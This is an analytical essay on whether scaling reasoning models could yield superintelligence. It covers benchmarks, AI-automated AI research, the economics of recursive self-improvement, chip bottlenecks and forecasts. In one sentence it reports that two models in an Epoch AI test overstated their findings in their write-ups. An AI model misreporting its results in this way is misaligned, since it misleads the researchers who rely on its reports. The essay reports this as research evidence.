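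The test is weaker evidence about how AI compares with people than its name suggests. The people who tried the original question from each group got 90.8% right, less than every model in the table scored on a single attempt. If a person's mistakes were independent, someone with that accuracy would get four questions in a row right only 68% of the time, and 16 in a row 21% of the time. Nobody measured how people do on the stricter test, so we can't conclude from the 86% figure that AI is less reliable than an ordinary person.

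The selection of questions also favours people over AI. The team kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong, which makes AI look worse than it would on everyday questions. It then dropped any that fewer than three of four people solved, which makes people look better.

The test does show that people and AI find different things hard. On the full set of original questions, people did best on vision and worst on mathematics and logic, while the models did the opposite. A superintelligent system would have to beat the best people at vision too, or be practically perfect at it, and a model that fails one in ten groups of simple vision questions meets neither standard.

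Mistakes also do more harm when the model expresses no doubt. Kelly and colleagues had another AI model look for signs of doubt in a sample of the wrong answers. OpenAI's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 7% of cases, Google's in 14% and Anthropic's in 39%, though a second AI judge put Anthropic's figure at 26%. The researchers didn't measure how often the models hedge when they are right, so the higher figure may just mean that Anthropic's models hedge more in general. But wrong answers from any of these models usually come without warning, which is a serious problem in law or medicine, where no proof checker can catch the mistake.

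This weakness may not last. GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4% on the stricter measure and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, so the failure rate fell by more than half. Most of the gain came from vision, where the score rose by 16 points.

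## Whether scaling reasoning could lead to superintelligence

Reasoning models could lead to superintelligence without being superintelligent themselves, if they become good enough at AI research to build better successors. The argument has four premises:

1. Scaling reasoning keeps making models better.
2. AI research is the kind of work that this training improves.
3. Automated research speeds up progress faster than new ideas become harder to find, even with a limited supply of chips.
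4. The progress eventually reaches virtually every kind of intellectual work.

The argument depends on all four premises, so moderate doubts about each one add up. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the probability that all four are true would be $0.8^4$, or about 41%. Superintelligence could still arrive if the argument fails, for example through better pre-training or a method that nobody has found yet.

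The gains from reasoning only need to continue until models can take over AI research. Through mid-2026, they showed no sign of slowing, although each further tenfold increase in reinforcement learning now costs much more than earlier ones did.

### How well reasoning training suits AI research

Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything people can definitely test. Mowshowitz quotes his warning that this includes "make AI better at making AI".

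Much of AI research can be tested automatically, as in mathematics. A developer can score thousands of training recipes by the loss each reaches with the same compute, or thousands of programs by how fast they run. But researchers also have to choose which problems are worth working on, and no program can check that choice.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured a skill between these two: choosing good experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. The model being tested described an experiment in words, a second model programmed and ran it, and the first model read the results and decided what to try next. Each run allowed 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, with at least two on each of the eight tasks, and used the best human attempt at each task for comparison.

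Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the experts' best attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). It needed about 17 hours of computing time to get a result that took the expert 40. Its runs cost $282 on average, while the experts' cost $9,123, including their pay. The efficiency of the best models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

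The quality of the final results, relative to the experts' results, has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, without the same acceleration. Both trends can be right, because scores tend to rise slowly late in a run. If the expert finishes with a score of 1 and each doubling of computing time adds 0.1, a model that finishes at 0.9 is half as efficient as the expert, and one that finishes at 1.1 is twice as efficient. A 22% better result then counts as a fourfold gain in efficiency, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from the choice of measure.

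Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model classify 540 of the final solutions by how original they were. There were no newly invented components in these solutions, in about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs, or in the human experts' solutions. The tasks evidently reward careful tuning and new combinations of known methods, so they can't show whether models are less inventive than people.

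The tasks also have a clear score to aim for, which real research often lacks. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The experts could see their scores, so the second comparison is unfair to the model, and four tasks are too few to measure the drop precisely.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led it. AI probably took over the easiest work first, so the remaining 74% may be much harder to hand over.

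### Where AI researchers still fall short

Models have done much worse when a task required a new idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew the method and still did not fully solve the task.

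Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) found a similar gap in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave agents two research questions with unpublished answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

Models are also poor judges of which projects are worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to rate research proposals, and kept 92 pairs on which they had clear preferences. Human researchers would agree with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from chance (50%) with only 92 pairs. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance, so newer models don't seem to be getting better at this.

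*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their research proposals with papers from 2026. The models matched the broad directions that researchers took but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This measure would penalise a model for having a better idea than anyone had that year, so it tests how well models predict what researchers will do more than how good the models' ideas are.

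Reasoning training improves a large part of AI research, but it has not yet done much for choosing problems or inventing methods. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 make it hard to argue that models can't have original ideas at all, since Alpöge credits Claude with tens of surprising steps in the Riemann proof, including the length of its chain of theta lifts. But a new training method may take weeks of expensive experiments to test, whereas a proof checker can confirm within hours that a mathematical idea works.

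### Can progress feed on itself?

AI probably already speeds up AI research. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the company's current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. METR's main estimate is that progress is now twice as fast, but the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if it includes other companies' models.

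AI can keep accelerating its own progress only if each improvement speeds up research enough to outweigh the added difficulty of finding the next one. If AI doubled a company's speed just once, the company would reach every later milestone sooner, but its pace would not keep rising.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this into a condition that companies could measure. They multiply the strengths of three links:

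- **From research to efficiency.** Efficiency here means how little compute a model of given ability takes to train. Research effort and efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so each doubling of efficiency has needed about twice the effort of the last to arrive on time. This gives the link a strength of 1.
- **From efficiency to ability.** Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the units of the formula, the strength is 6.5.
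- **From ability back to research.** Each extra point on the index raises research productivity by some proportion $u$.

Progress keeps accelerating, with no extra chips or staff, if

$$1 \times 6.5 \times u > 1$$

This requires $u$ to be more than about 15% per point. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that $u$ has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

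The table shows what this means for a company whose efficiency takes 12 months to double the first time, assuming its chips and staff stay fixed and twice the research effort halves the time.

| Gain in research productivity per point | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 12 months | 16 months | 21 months | 28 months |
| 15.4% | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
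| 20% | 12 months | 10 months | 8 months | 6 months |

In the first row, AI helps with the research but each doubling still takes longer than the one before, while in the last row each doubling takes less time. A fairly small change in one uncertain number is therefore enough to turn a slowdown into an explosion. The 9% estimate is rough, and Cunningham and colleagues say the true figure has been rising. They also leave out any improvement in how well AI chooses experiments.

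Jaffe and Sherburn add that improvement to the model. If AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, they find that progress would be self-reinforcing over most of the plausible range of assumptions. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, that happens only in the upper half of the range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of the budget. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that skill on a single chip grows at the same rate as skill on the huge experiments that companies run.

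### Waiting for the chips

The supply of chips matters because an AI can write an experiment in minutes and then wait days for it to finish. Suppose a new training method takes four months of thinking and programming and eight months of running experiments. If AI does the thinking and programming 100 times faster, the project still takes just over eight months, which is only 1.5 times as fast. If AI also chooses experiments well enough to need 2.3 times less computing, the experiments take about 3.5 months and the whole project becomes 3.4 times as fast. The results on choosing experiments matter so much to the argument because the supply of chips quickly limits the gains from faster programming alone.

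The same arithmetic applies to work that AI can't yet do. If Claude did its 26% of Anthropic's research instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To speed it up further, AI would also have to help people with their share.

Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI may speed up progress only temporarily. AI might be very good at improving one part of training and useless at another. In Xiaomi's large run, for example, writing the attempts took 44% of the compute. Even if AI eliminated that compute, the run would be only 1.8 times as efficient, and further gains would have to come from other parts of the run. Some improvements also have a limit. A program that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip.

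Revenue from better models could ease the shortage by paying for more chips. But a company has to order, house and power those chips, so this feedback is much slower than an AI rewriting its own training code.

The evidence so far suggests that the feedback loop is real but incomplete. METR's finding that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research deserves a lot of weight, because METR saw far more than outsiders can. But METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. It is still unclear whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself.

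### From AI research to everything else

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be limited to some abilities. Cunningham and colleagues separate the abilities that help AI research from those that matter to the wider economy, and show that the first can accelerate without the second. AI might become superhuman at optimising software and at much of mathematics and programming, while improving only slowly at teaching, diplomacy or running a hospital.

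Supporters of the argument can reply that an AI that is a brilliant researcher would not have to rely on today's training methods. It could look for ways to learn from fewer examples or to judge work that no program can check. This is the best reason to expect progress to spread, since human researchers are already working on these problems and AI could do much more of the work.

But to develop a better judge of legal advice, for example, the AI would need a way to tell whether a new judge was better. It would have to consult experts, follow real cases or compare its judgments with results that take years to appear. Some knowledge also comes only from the physical world. If a medical trial follows patients for five years, a system that thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait five years for the results.

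Human experts have to wait for the results of trials, so a superintelligence could outperform them without instant access to every fact. It would need to learn more than they do from the same evidence. The delay still weakens predictions that broad superintelligence will follow within months of automated AI research, because practice in many fields can't go as fast as practice on code.

### Whether a further breakthrough is needed

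Some researchers think scaling reasoning won't be enough for superintelligence because today's models lack something basic. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* describes what's missing as the flexible reasoning that lets people apply what they learn in one field to others. It reports that some researchers expect this to take longer than AI companies think, because nobody yet understands intelligence well enough.

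A more specific candidate is **continual learning**, the ability to keep learning lasting skills from experience while working. Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that the lack of this ability is a huge obstacle to replacing human workers. A new employee may be less useful than a language model on the first day but far more useful after six months, having learned the customers' habits and which mistakes to avoid. A reasoning model can work something out in a long chain of thought, but doing so doesn't change its weights, so the next conversation starts with the same model.

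Developers can partly make up for this by letting agents keep notes, which helped a lot on ARC-AGI-3. Notes work well for facts and rules but less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as noticing that a client is unhappy. A company can also retrain its model on past work, but it would need to do this often and without damaging what the model already knows.

If continual learning does require a breakthrough, AI might still find it, though its weakness at inventing methods matters most here. Models are already good at the kind of search that could find a clever combination of known techniques. But if the solution takes an idea as new as the ones AI failed to reproduce in Epoch AI's test, people may have to supply it, and nobody can say how long that would take. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt short forecasts, but not to think that superintelligence is impossible.

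### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts two milestones. A **superhuman AI researcher** is roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. A **top-expert-dominating AI** is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks. This is close to superintelligence, but doesn't require beating the experts by a wide margin.

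Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that they all now expect the superhuman researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably in 2027 |
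| AI Futures Project | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | Human-level AI | Two to three years from October 2026 |

Sentinel, a forecasting group, previously expected superhuman AI in 2031, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026). AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) lists Hassabis's forecast, which is for less capable AI than the others.

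The AI Futures Project changed its mind mainly because of METR's report. It calculates that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had also expected a smaller speed-up, of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Lifland and colleagues then projected the trend in several ways. Extending recent progress in research taste puts the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. Their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

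These results support each other less than they seem to, because most of them depend on data from Anthropic. If METR's lower figure of 1.4 times is closer to the truth, the part of the speed-up due to AI would be about 1.3 times instead of 1.7, and the forecasts based on it would shift to later dates. The staff reports are also doubtful. METR (2026) had warned in May that an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence, partly because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

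The forecasts have also changed quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes in August, and the large revision followed in November. Forecasters should change their minds in response to important new evidence, but a date that moves this much within three months could easily move again.

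A superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is now a reasonable forecast, though AI's weak results at inventing methods and judging proposals make it less likely than the AI Futures Project suggests. Superintelligence by the end of 2027 is a much bolder forecast, because within about a year AI would have to overcome those weaknesses, sustain its own progress on a limited supply of chips, and master fields with very little good practice material.
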